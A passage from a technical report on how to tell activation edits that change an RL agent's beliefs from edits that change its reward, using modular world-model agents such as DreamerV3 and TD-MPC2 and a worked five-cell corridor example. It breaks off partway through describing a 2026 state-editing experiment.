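# Using agents with separate world-model and reward components to tell belief edits from reward edits

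## How a model-based agent is divided into parts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act from a numerical signal called reward. Most modern agents are neural networks, and researchers can redirect a trained one without retraining it, by changing numbers inside the network while it runs. Working out what such a change did to the agent is harder. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5. The mouse then often ignored the cheese and went to the empty part of the maze that matched that activation.

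Two explanations fit the agent's walk to the empty square equally well. The agent may now believe the cheese is there and still want cheese, or it may still register the real cheese but now want to reach that square instead. People disagreed about this from the start. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in the post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, treated the edited channel as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations", and a commenter asked why it was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese was. One reply held that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is already counts as changing its motivation, but that gives up the distinction at issue.

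The question looks easier for a modular agent, which has separate trained components for working out its situation, predicting what happens next and predicting reward. An experimenter who changes the reward component knows that reward was the target. With enough edits of this sort, each labeled by type, the experimenter might be able to train and test an edit classifier, which takes measurements of an edited agent and outputs belief edit, reward edit or neither. The hope is then to run the classifier on networks like the mouse's, which have no such separate components.

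### Reward, value and the tools for looking inside

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function and a discount factor γ. For the maze network, the reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less.

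The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. A state can have a high value but give no reward itself. With γ = 0.997, a square 100 steps short of the cheese has a value of about 7.4 (10 × 0.997¹⁰⁰), though the agent gets no reward for standing on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The confusion is especially harmful here because a value combines what the agent expects to happen with how much reward it gets when that happens. If the estimate for a square falls from 8 to 4, the agent may now consider cheese half as likely there or half as rewarding.

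An activation edit changes a network's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A crude example is setting one activation to +5.5. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes the typical method as adding a scaled "steering vector" to a hidden representation.

A linear probe is a small linear model that a researcher fits to predict some quantity, say the position of the cheese, from a network's activations, without changing them. If the fit is good, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the network may not be using it, so researchers like to follow a probe with an edit. Turner, Mini and colleagues cite a team that did both on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The team used non-linear probes to recover the state of the board, and changed the moves the network predicted by editing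 its representation of the board. Later work found that linear probes were enough to recover the board state.

### DreamerV3, step by step

The best-known modular agents are those of the Dreamer family. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3. It ran with one configuration on more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. DreamerV3 consists of a world model, an actor and a critic, and the world model itself has six parts.

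At step t the world model first updates its recurrent state h, a vector that carries information forward from earlier steps:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ₋₁ is the last action, and z will be explained in a moment. The update involves no chance, and the current image has not come in yet. The encoder then takes the image xₜ together with hₜ and produces a probability distribution, from which the agent draws a sample:

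zₜ ~ q(zₜ ∣ hₜ, xₜ)

In DreamerV3 this sample is a list of discrete values. The pair {hₜ, zₜ} is the latent state, the agent's internal summary of its situation, inferred from its past observations and actions. If DreamerV3 has anything like a belief that the cheese is behind the left-hand wall, the latent state is the place to look for it, because the components that choose actions and predict reward take only this state as input.

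A dynamics predictor guesses z from h alone, without the image:

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ ∣ hₜ)

The agent can therefore predict the future without images. At each step, it uses ẑ in place of z, picks an action, updates h, and predicts the next ẑ. The recurrent update and the dynamics predictor together form what other papers would call the dynamics model.

Three more components read the latent state. The reward head predicts the immediate reward, the continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on (c = 1) or stops (c = 0), and the decoder reconstructs the image:

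r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ)

ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ)

x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ)

The reward head outputs probabilities over exponentially spaced bins, and the predicted reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. The decoder is there to force information about the image into the latent state, and it takes no part in choosing actions. It is also useful to anyone who edits the latent state, because it can turn the edited version back into a picture.

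All six parts learn from recorded experience by minimising one loss with three terms. The prediction term penalises errors in the image, the reward and the continuation flag. The dynamics term pulls the predictor's distribution towards the encoder's:

max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and sg means that this term does not update the encoder. The last term, with weight 0.1 against 1 for the others, does update the encoder, moving it towards states that are easier to predict. Both KL terms stop affecting training below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits); otherwise the model could score well with states that were perfectly predictable but carried almost no information. Because all the terms belong to one loss, the reward head's errors also update the encoder, so the two are not trained separately even though the reward head has its own output.

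The actor and critic both take the latent state sₜ = {hₜ, zₜ} as input. The actor gives a distribution over actions, π(aₜ ∣ sₜ), and the critic gives a distribution over the return from that state. They learn by imagination training. Starting from the latent states of recorded experience, the dynamics model and the actor generate trajectories 16 steps long, and the reward head assigns a reward to each step. The critic learns to predict an estimate of the return, G, which the algorithm works out backwards from the end of the trajectory:

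Gₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λGₜ₊₁], with G₁₆ = v₁₆

Here v is the critic's current prediction, and λ sets how much weight later rewards get relative to that prediction. The actor then makes actions more likely if their estimated return exceeded the critic's prediction and less likely if it fell short, with a small bonus for keeping its choices random.

Two terms in this formula matter to an editor: the critic's value estimate v and the continuation flag c. If reward came in at a steady rate, then at γ = 0.997 the first 16 steps would hold less than 5% of the discounted total, and the rest would reach the actor only through v. The critic is also trained with a second, smaller loss (weight 0.3) on recorded trajectories with the rewards the agent actually received, so the reward head is not quite its only source of training signal. Editing the continuation head to predict that the episode is about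 to end changes a prediction about the world, but it affects the actor like a cut in value because c multiplies everything after the current step.

### Acting from a trained actor, and acting by planning

After training, DreamerV3 acts by updating h, encoding the image into z and sampling an action from the actor, "without lookahead planning". It does not use the dynamics predictor, the reward head, the continuation head, the decoder or the critic. Replacing the reward head of a trained DreamerV3 with a random number generator would therefore not change the agent's behavior. Imagination training has already encoded whatever the agent pursues in the actor's weights, so changing it through the reward head requires training the actor again.

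PlaNet, the predecessor from which Dreamer takes its recurrent world model, works the other way. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, gave it no policy network and no value network. At every step it infers what the algorithm calls a "belief over current state" and then searches:

1. It samples many candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
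2. It runs each one through the dynamics model and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way.
3. It refits the Gaussian to the best sequences and repeats.

After a fixed number of planning rounds, the agent takes the first action of the average plan, looks at the new image and starts over. This is called decision-time planning. It keeps every part in use, so altering the reward model can change the next action without retraining.

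PlaNet is shortsighted because it ignores rewards beyond its planning horizon. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) gave this as a reason for building the first Dreamer, which replaced PlaNet's search with a learned actor and a learned value model. Across 20 visual control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after five million steps, against 332 for PlaNet.

TD-MPC2 sits between the two. It has an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward head, a terminal value function Q and a policy prior, but no decoder. The first four learn jointly from errors in the predicted next latent state, reward and value. At each decision it searches over action sequences much as PlaNet does, but it scores each sequence by the predicted rewards up to the horizon plus a discounted Q for everything after. The policy prior proposes some of the candidate sequences. If someone edited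 only the reward head, the planner would score the next few steps by the new reward and everything later by a Q trained on the old one. Some candidate sequences would still come from a policy trained to maximise that Q. The label "reward edit" would correctly describe where the edit was made, but the agent would be acting partly on the new reward and partly on the old one.

Both designs are still in use. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) builds one version of its method on TD-MPC2 and another on DreamerV3. It argues that a disturbance to the encoder spoils one prediction at a time in an agent without a world model, but that in an agent that rolls a model forward, the error passes from each predicted state to the next and grows over the horizon. The argument best fits planners such as TD-MPC2. DreamerV3 does no rollouts when it acts, although its recurrent state can still carry an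 error from one step to the next. So the same kind of edit to the latent state should spread through a whole predicted future in TD-MPC2, but only through the agent's memory in DreamerV3.

The parts of Dreamer 4 share a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train a tokenizer, which compresses video frames and can decode them again, and a dynamics transformer, which predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. They then add "agent tokens" that carry the current task, and small heads predict the policy, the reward and later the value from these tokens. The agent tokens can attend to everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can attend to them, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. DreamerV3 gets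 the same one-way flow of information by using separate networks.

DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 also differ in training order. DreamerV3 trains all its parts concurrently, while Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. The first phase trains the dynamics on video and actions, without reward. The second adds the policy and reward heads and continues training the transformer. The third, imagination training, freezes the transformer and updates only the policy and value heads. A researcher who wanted a state estimate unaffected by reward could in principle stop after the first phase, but there would not yet be an agent to edit.

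### What an end-to-end policy lacks

An end-to-end policy maps observations to actions and has no component designated as a world model or reward. One example is the maze network, which passes a 64 × 64 image through 15 convolutional layers with 3.5 million parameters and outputs probabilities for five actions. It was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method that uses a value estimate as a baseline to reduce noise in the training signal.

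| Agent | State estimate | Dynamics model | Reward head | Value estimate | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | yes | yes | yes | none | search with the model |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | search with the model, then Q |
| DreamerV3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | trained actor |
| Dreamer 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | trained policy head |
| Maze policy | no designated part | none | none | yes, for training | trained policy |

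The gaps in the last row make it hard to tell belief edits from reward edits in the maze network. Reward was only a number used to adjust the weights during training, and the trained network has no part that predicts it. The network may well have learned something that works like a map, and something else that works like a liking for cheese or for the top-right corner, but a researcher has to find them. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese by inspecting 128 channels by eye. The value estimate is the only labelled quantity, and it cannot be used to distinguish the two kinds of edit, since a change of belief and a change of reward would both produce a fall in value.

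### Known parts as an answer key

An edit classifier needs examples with correct labels. No one can supply them for the maze network, because the correct label for the +5.5 edit is itself in dispute. In a modular agent, the edited component seems to determine the correct label: a change to the latent state is a belief edit, and a change to the reward head is a reward edit. A label based on which component the experimenter edited is a site label, and an experimenter can produce thousands of them before running a single episode.

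Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a standard result about agents that cannot see the whole state of the world. The ideal summary of such an agent's history is an exact belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done. With this belief state and correct models of transitions, observations and reward, the agent can compute the best achievable values for any reward defined on the hidden states. Because the same belief works for every such reward, an experimenter in this ideal case can change either one without changing the other. Kim classes Dreamer's latent state as a belief state of this type, but a learned one only approximates the ideal. Kim also warns that a state good enough for predicting observations may still leave out distinctions that matter for reward or for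 choosing actions.

In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) made an edit of this kind to a trained DreamerV3, keeping all the weights fixed and adjusting the recurrent state h at the moment of decision. The procedure rolls the world model forward from the current state, measures how uncertain the predicted future is, takes a gradient step on h to reduce that uncertainty and recomputes z from the same image. After several rounds, the actor chooses its action from the revised state. A penalty keeps the new z close to the old one, and the objective has no reward term. Judged by where it is made, this is a clear belief edit. However, Benfeghoul and colleagues deliberately let the gradients run through the actor as well, so that the revised state might lead to better trajectories. They therefore chose the new state estimate partly for the actions that would follow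 from it.

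## What counts as a belief edit and a reward edit

Whether Benfeghoul and colleagues made a belief edit depends on whether we define the term by the component they changed or by how the agent changed as a result.

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a classic animal experiment for each part. In contingency degradation, an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts getting the food whether or not it presses. It presses less, so it must have learned something about what pressing does. In devaluation, the animal learns one action for food pellets and another for sugar solution, eats its fill of one of them, and then chooses between the actions.

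In a modular agent, the same distinction can be stated component by component. Information passes along a chain:

observation → latent state → predicted futures → predicted reward → action

Here s is the latent state, d(s, a) is the next state the dynamics model predicts after action a, and R(s) is the reward head's output. A belief edit changes the s the agent forms from a given history, or d(s, a) for a given s and a, but leaves R(s) the same for every s. A reward edit changes R(s) for some s but leaves the latent state and d unchanged. DreamerV3's continuation flag, which predicts whether the episode goes on, counts as part of the predicted future, so changing it is a belief edit.

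The definitions hold each component's input fixed because a change early in the chain alters the output of every later component. When a disturbed encoder leads to wrong predictions, as Park and colleagues describe, the dynamics model is still the same function and only its input has changed.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, trained a world model and a reward head, then altered how the environment responded to actions, for instance by remapping the actuators. They updated only the dynamics model, using the transitions the agent observed as it acted, and kept the encoder and reward head frozen. After 500 episodes, the prediction error had fallen by an average of 83% over eight such alterations, and the mean best planning score had risen from 0.267 to 0.678. In their illustrations, the frozen model ranked the worse of two plans higher, and the updated model ranked them correctly.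 The predicted reward of each plan could change a lot while R stayed the same function. Their method updates weights, so it is not an activation edit, but it otherwise fits the definition of a belief edit well.

The definitions separate belief edits from reward edits by how the planner uses each prediction, even though the reward head is a predictor too. It learns what number the environment will send, and further training corrects its mistakes, so one could object that a reward edit is just a false belief about reward. But the planner takes the predicted states as given and picks whichever action leads to the highest predicted reward, so the reward head does the job of a preference when the agent chooses.

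### Where an edit is made and what it changes

A site label identifies the component that was edited, while a functional label identifies which of s, d and R changed when their inputs were held fixed. The two agree in simple cases but can differ in others, so the site label may be wrong about what the edit changed.

Suppose the reward is "agent at target". The reward head reads the agent's and the target's positions from the latent state and predicts a reward when they match. Overwriting the target's position is a belief edit, by site and by function, even though the agent heads somewhere new and most people watching would say it had been given a new goal. The reward head still predicts a reward for being at the target, but the agent is wrong about where the target is.

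The answer changes if the position is stored elsewhere. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) gives an example in which the goal's coordinates are constants inside a symbolic reward function, which returns 1 when the agent's cell matches them. Moving the goal in this example means changing the reward function, so it is a reward edit. Knowing that someone moved the agent's target is therefore not enough to label the edit.

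An edit whose site is the latent state can still be a reward edit by function when different components read different copies of that state. For example, an experimenter might swap the codes for two objects only in the copy that the reward head reads. The decoder and the dynamics model still receive the original, so the agent's picture of the scene is unaffected. But if P is the swap, the agent's reward function is now R(P(s)) instead of R(s).

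Edits at some sites have no obvious label. When Hansen and colleagues train one TD-MPC2 agent on many tasks, they give it a learned vector for each task, and all five components take that vector as input. Changing the vector could alter how the agent encodes the scene, what it predicts, what it finds rewarding, or all three. Because the components of most such agents train together, even an edit confined to the latent state may carry some value information.

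A site label also doesn't indicate how strong an edit is. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) studies a network that predicts where another agent is going, with separate inputs for what that agent believes is open and what it wants. The experimenters marked the agent's true goal as closed in the belief input, marked alternatives of the same category as open, and left the other inputs alone. The predicted probability of the goal reliably fell, but only by about 0.02 when the network had seen a quarter of the path, and by less when it had seen half. Changing the desire input shifted the predictions much more, across whole categories of destination. Both inputs do roughly what their names suggest, but the effect of the belief edit would be easy to miss in a single trial.

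### Three edits with the same effect

Different pairs of beliefs and rewards can produce the same policy. A small example, written for this report rather than taken from a published experiment, shows what this means for labels.

An agent starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor, with a cup in cell 1 and a piece of cheese in cell 5. Reaching either end finishes the episode. The reward is 1 for the cheese and 0 for the cup, and the discount γ is 0.9. The agent plans at decision time, with a horizon long enough to cover every relevant route.

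If the agent goes right, it reaches the cheese on its second move, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it goes left, its best option is to turn round in cell 2, because reaching the cup would end the episode with no reward. It would then reach the cheese on its fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. This is lower than 0.9, so the agent goes right.

Now make one of three edits:

- **Object swap.** Change the latent state so that the cheese is in cell 1 and the cup in cell 5. Going left now leads to cheese in two moves and is worth 0.9. Going right means turning back in cell 4, and is worth 0.729.
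- **Reward swap.** Leave the scene alone, but make the reward head predict 1 for the cup and 0 for the cheese. Going left reaches the cup in two moves, for 0.9, and going right first gives 0.729.
- **Move swap.** Leave the scene and the rewards alone, but make the dynamics model predict that "left" leads to the next higher cell and "right" to the next lower one. The agent still wants the cheese in cell 5 and expects "left" to take it there in two moves, so "left" is worth 0.9 and "right" 0.729.

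All three edits reverse the two numbers exactly. If they stay in place, each makes "left" the better move in cells 2, 3 and 4, so the agent walks to the cup in every case. The object swap and the move swap are belief edits and the reward swap is a reward edit, but watching the agent in this corridor would not tell them apart.

The agent's action values in other cells help a little. In cell 2, "left" is worth 1 and "right" 0.81 after either the object swap or the reward swap, but after the move swap "left" is worth 0.81 and "right" 0. A full set of values therefore identifies the move swap, but it can't distinguish the object swap from the reward swap, because those two produce the same values in every cell.

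Measurements inside the agent do separate them:

| Edit | Value of left, right in cell 3 | Decoded scene | Predicted cell after "left" from cell 3 | Reward head on a stored state, agent at cheese | Functional label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729, 0.9 | cup in 1, cheese in 5 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Object swap | 0.9, 0.729 | cheese in 1, cup in 5 | 2 | 1 | belief edit |
| Reward swap | 0.9, 0.729 | cup in 1, cheese in 5 | 2 | 0 | reward edit |
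| Move swap | 0.9, 0.729 | cup in 1, cheese in 5 | 4 | 1 | belief edit |

The experimenter records the stored state in the reward column from the unedited agent as it stands on the cheese, and later feeds it straight into the reward head. If the experimenter instead placed the agent in cell 5 and ran it with the object swap on, the edited state would represent the agent as being on the cup. The reward head would then correctly output 0, and a belief edit would look like a reward edit.

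Each of these measurements is harder in real agents. DreamerV3 has a decoder that can draw the edited scene, but TD-MPC2 has none, so someone has to train a probe on unedited latent states, and it may not work on edited ones. The one-step prediction should include the continuation flag as well as the next state. If an edit made the agent expect the episode to end as soon as it moved right, going right would be worth nothing and the agent would turn left, even though the decoded scene and the reward head were unchanged.

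Testing a reward head on one stored state is also not enough, because the head may have changed somewhere else. Checking which outcomes get the highest reward is not enough either. Doubling every reward in the corridor gives values of 1.8 and 1.458 and changes no choice. Adding 1 to the reward for every step keeps cheese ahead of the cup by the same margin, but two moves to the cheese are now worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while pacing back and forth forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent would never finish the episode. Both are reward edits by the definition above, though only the second changes behaviour.

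*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that ran something close to the reward swap and the move swap on people. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence followed by a different reward. They then saw the later parts of the sequences again, with either the rewards or the third stimuli exchanged. Finally, they chose between the two starting stimuli. Either exchange should reverse the preference of someone who works out where each start leads. The experimenters knew which change they had made because they made it in the world, but someone editing a network has to check which kind of change the edit made.

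### Edits that last one step and edits that stay

Suppose the experimenter makes the object swap only once, at the first decision. The agent moves left to cell 2. The encoder reads the next image correctly, so the latent state again has the cheese in cell 5. Going right is now worth 0.81 and continuing left is worth 0, so the agent turns round and reaches the cheese two moves late, with a return of 0.729 instead of 0.9. If the experimenter reapplies the swap after every image, the agent never recovers the correct view of the scene, so it walks to the cup and gets a return of 0.

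Observation corrects beliefs but not desires, so recovery can distinguish a belief edit from a reward edit, but only if both edits last equally long. A reward swap made by changing the reward head's activations during a single decision also vanishes at the next one, and the agent also turns round in cell 2. A change to the reward head's weights would persist, but so would a change to the dynamics model's weights. A dataset that paired one-time state edits with lasting reward edits would therefore teach an edit classifier to detect how long an edit lasted.

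DreamerV3 is a harder case because its latent state has two parts, z and the recurrent state h. While the agent acts, each new image replaces z but not h.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, tested whether z or h carries an edit forward. They edited DreamerV3's prediction of z at one step, leaving h unchanged at that step, and let the model predict further steps without images. Restoring a later z to its unedited value left most of the effect in place, but restoring h removed it, so the edit had entered through z and then persisted in h.

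That suggests the corridor result is limited, because every image there shows both objects. If the cheese were behind a wall, the next image would not contradict the edit, and h could carry the false location forward until the agent looked. A one-time belief edit should therefore wear off faster for things in view than for things out of view. A reward edit should not show this difference.

Reapplied edits cause prediction errors that differ by edit. With the object swap in force, the agent predicts a scene with cheese in cell 1, but the next image shows cheese in cell 5. With the move swap, it predicts that it will be in cell 4 but finds itself in cell 2. With the reward swap, it predicts every image correctly and is wrong only about the reward, which it expects at the end but doesn't receive. DreamerV3's training loss already includes a measure of errors in predicting images, the KL divergence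 between the z it inferred from the image and the z it predicted. An experimenter could compute this for each edited run without a decoder.

### When editing the reward head does nothing

The corridor agent plans, so it uses its reward head at every decision. Hafner and colleagues built DreamerV3 to choose actions with its actor alone. If its actor were frozen, the reward swap would change the reward head's output on the stored state from 1 to 0, but DreamerV3 would still walk to the cheese.

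The site label for this edit is "reward edit". The functional label depends on whether the reward head or the actor defines the agent's valuation. The reward head now ranks the cup above the cheese, but the actor learned from the old reward head, and only the actor selects actions. Calling this a reward edit would add an example to the dataset in which the agent's valuation supposedly changed but its behavior could never reflect the change. It makes more sense to require that the edited component can affect the agent's actions, and to label the edit "neither" if it can't.

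Decision-time planning provides such a route, though how well it works depends on the planner. Written out, TD-MPC2's score for a plan of H steps is:

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(z_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H)

Here z is TD-MPC2's latent state, and Q still reflects the old reward. For a planner like this at cell 3 of the corridor, with old values of 0.81 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 3 and 1 for cell 4, the effect of the reward swap depends on H. If H = 1, no reward of either kind is within reach, so the planner relies on the old values. Going right scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going left scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the edit has no effect. If H = 2, the cup is within reach, and going left twice scores 0.9. The best plan that begins by going right turns back to cell 3 and scores 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729, so the edit has its full effect.

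TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead, so a reward edit could easily miss a target four or more steps away. Removing the value function Q gives a cleaner reward edit, but the agent may no longer be able to do the task. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports a test that kept TD-MPC2's trained dynamics, dropped both its reward and value heads, and scored plans by the distance between a decoded state and a goal state. On two pole swing-up tasks, the planner did little better than chance with horizons of up to 10 steps and needed 20 to 50 to succeed. At those longer horizons, the version given the physical state matched TD-MPC2's usual return of about 900, while the version that worked from images levelled off at about 550 on one task and 400 on the other as its prediction errors built up.

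The other route is to retrain the actor in imagination. In the original Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues hold the world model fixed while the agent learns behaviour, so an experimenter can change the reward head and run that phase again. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses the same idea. Its agent first explores without a task and learns a world model. When later given a reward function, it fits a reward predictor on the latent states and trains a new actor and critic inside the model. After replacing their agent's reward function, Tamassia and colleagues can either plan by tree search with no further learning or train a new actor and critic in imagination, and neither route requires new experience in the environment.

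If DreamerV3 resumed its normal training after a reward edit, the reward head would fit the recorded rewards again and the edit would disappear. The critic also learns partly from recorded rewards, so the experimenter would have to relabel them or turn off the part of the critic's loss that uses them. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the policy head as a "behavioral prior" during imagination training, so a policy retrained on an edited reward would still be drawn towards its old behaviour.

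A retrained agent can be a very good example of changed reward, because its encoder and dynamics are the same as before and its behaviour follows the new reward. But its actor has new weights, so the agent is not an example of an activation edit. To redirect an agent through its reward head with activation edits, an experimenter needs an agent that plans.

### Edits to the critic and the actor

DreamerV3 does not use its critic to act either, so editing the critic after training does not change its actions, but TD-MPC2 uses its value estimate to help choose every action. If we return to the corridor planner with H = 1, undo the reward swap, and exchange the stored values of cells 2 and 4, going left scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. This edit reverses the scores exactly, as the other three did, but the decoded scene, the one-step prediction and the reward head's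 output are the same as in the unedited agent.

It is not clear what a critic edit should be called, because a value combines belief and reward. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, writes the value of a state under a policy π as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

summed over all states s′. M(s, s′) is how often the agent can expect to be in s′ if it starts from s, with later visits discounted, and r(s′) is the reward there. Counting the cheese's reward on arrival, cell 3 has M = 0.9 for the cheese and r = 1, so V = 0.9. Suppose someone lowers the stored value to 0.729. That fits M = 0.729 with r = 1 as well as M = 0.9 with r = 0.81, and the critic stores only the product. M also depends on the policy, which means that a change in what the agent expects itself to do would lower V in the same way.

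Some agents store M and r separately, using a successor representation. A change in reward takes effect at once because the agent just multiplies M by the new r. When an action starts leading somewhere different, the agent has to relearn M, because M summarises many steps. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) use this difference to tell people's strategies apart in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. Agents that plan with a model should adapt to changes in both rewards and transitions. Agents that store only values should adapt to neither, and agents with a successor representation should adapt to many reward changes but not to transition changes.

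This is the reverse of the DreamerV3 problem. In an agent with a successor representation, editing a one-step prediction would count as a belief edit because of where it is made, but it would not change the agent's next choice. The behavioural pattern also depends on discounting. When Musial and colleagues simulated the strategies on their task, the successor representation showed its expected pattern only when the agent discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed to adapt to any of the changes. So the result of a behavioural test meant to identify the edit may instead reflect how the agent computes value or how heavily it discounts the future.

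An edit to the actor is even further from both definitions. If someone raises the actor's output for "left", the agent goes left while its latent state still places the cheese in cell 5, its dynamics model still predicts that "left" leads to cell 2, and its reward head still scores cheese above the alternatives. Psychologists class behaviour of this sort as habit. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes goal-directed action as guided by desire for an outcome and belief that the action will cause it, and distinguishes it from habit, which builds up through reinforcement without any anticipation of the goal.

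Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, make the same three-way split between an agent's belief about the state, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns these into an action. They point out that failures of all three can look alike from outside. They then measure how far an action falls short of the best one by the agent's own lights:

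gap = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, g is the value the agent puts on that state, and E averages over the states the agent thinks it might be in. If the agent acts on its beliefs and preferences, the gap is zero. For the corridor, the difference between the two action values serves the same purpose. After the object swap, the reward swap or the move swap, the agent still takes the action that its edited beliefs and rewards favour, so the difference is zero. After the actor edit, it takes an action worth 0.729 when another is worth 0.9, so the difference is 0.171.

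On a trained network, this measure depends on how accurately belief and value are estimated. Okcu and colleagues applied it to a language model that moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They read the model's beliefs from its activations with probes and inferred g from its choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four actions to choose from, so some of the measured gap may be error in g. Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

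An edit classifier therefore needs a third label, "neither", for edits that act directly on the choice of action, edits to a critic, edits that cannot affect the action, and edits that change both belief and reward. An example of the last kind is making the object swap and the reward swap together in the corridor. This puts the cup in cell 5 and makes it worth 1, so going right is worth 0.9 again and the agent behaves as if it had not been edited. A classifier with only two labels would have to label all of these as belief edits or reward edits, and it would probably do so with some confidence.

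Site labels are not useful for end-to-end policies, because they put every edit in the third class. The whole maze network, for example, is in effect an actor, so going by site alone, the +5.5 edit and every other edit to that network would be labeled "neither". A functional label could still apply, but someone would first have to find measurements in the network that serve the same purposes as the decoded scene, the one-step prediction and the reward head.

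## Experiments that edit the state inside trained world models

The object swap in the corridor was easy to specify because it only meant putting the cheese in cell 1 and the cup in cell 5. A trained world model's state is hundreds or thousands of numbers with no separate entry for "cheese", so an experimenter first has to work out which numbers to change and by how much. Several groups tried this in 2026. Their edits usually worked, with effects lasting at least several steps, when they could copy the correct internal state. Edits they had to estimate from examples mostly did very little and sometimes made the model's predictions worse.

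### Did the intended variable move?

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, looked for game variables inside two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in stages. Linear probes on IRIS recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same probes did worse than guessing the average on raw pixels, so IRIS had computed something useful. Probes for the paddle scored above 0.99 on both IRIS and raw pixels, so the paddle result is weak evidence about what the model had learned.

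Zhang then edited IRIS's hidden states on Breakout. The edit uses the direction w along which the probe reads a variable, scaled to length 1, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state x at layer 5:

x′ = x + αw

Larger edits changed IRIS's next-token predictions more, as measured by KL divergence. The correlation between edit size and KL divergence was about 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and doesn't merely contain them.

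However, this doesn't show that the ball moved. KL measures how much the predictions changed, not how they changed, so it could be the same whether the ball moved left, moved right or dissolved into noise. A random direction might also have given the same correlation between α and KL, and Zhang describes no test of one. For small edits, KL grows roughly with the square of the edit's size in any direction that affects the output. The measured KL values were indeed small, at 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle when α was 40. If α is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97. The paddle's larger KL is also hard to interpret, because α = 40 may represent a much longer move for the paddle than for the ball.

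Looking at the model's prediction is a more direct way to check what an edit changed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a world model whose predictions must pass through a layer of named concepts. Setting "Moka Pot" to zero and "Pan" to one made the moka pots fade out of the predicted image and a pan fade in. The concept names label the edit, and the image confirms the label. However, this is a single illustrated scene, and most world models have no named concepts to set.

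Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, worked without named concepts but added the controls that Zhang's edits lacked. Their recurrent model has a state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that collide in a square arena. The edit is supposed to change one component of one disc's velocity. They constructed it in four steps:

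1. Run the model on 1,024 pairs of histories that match until step 7, when the velocity of one disc differs, and subtract one resulting state from the other.
2. Find the few directions in the state that account for most of these differences.
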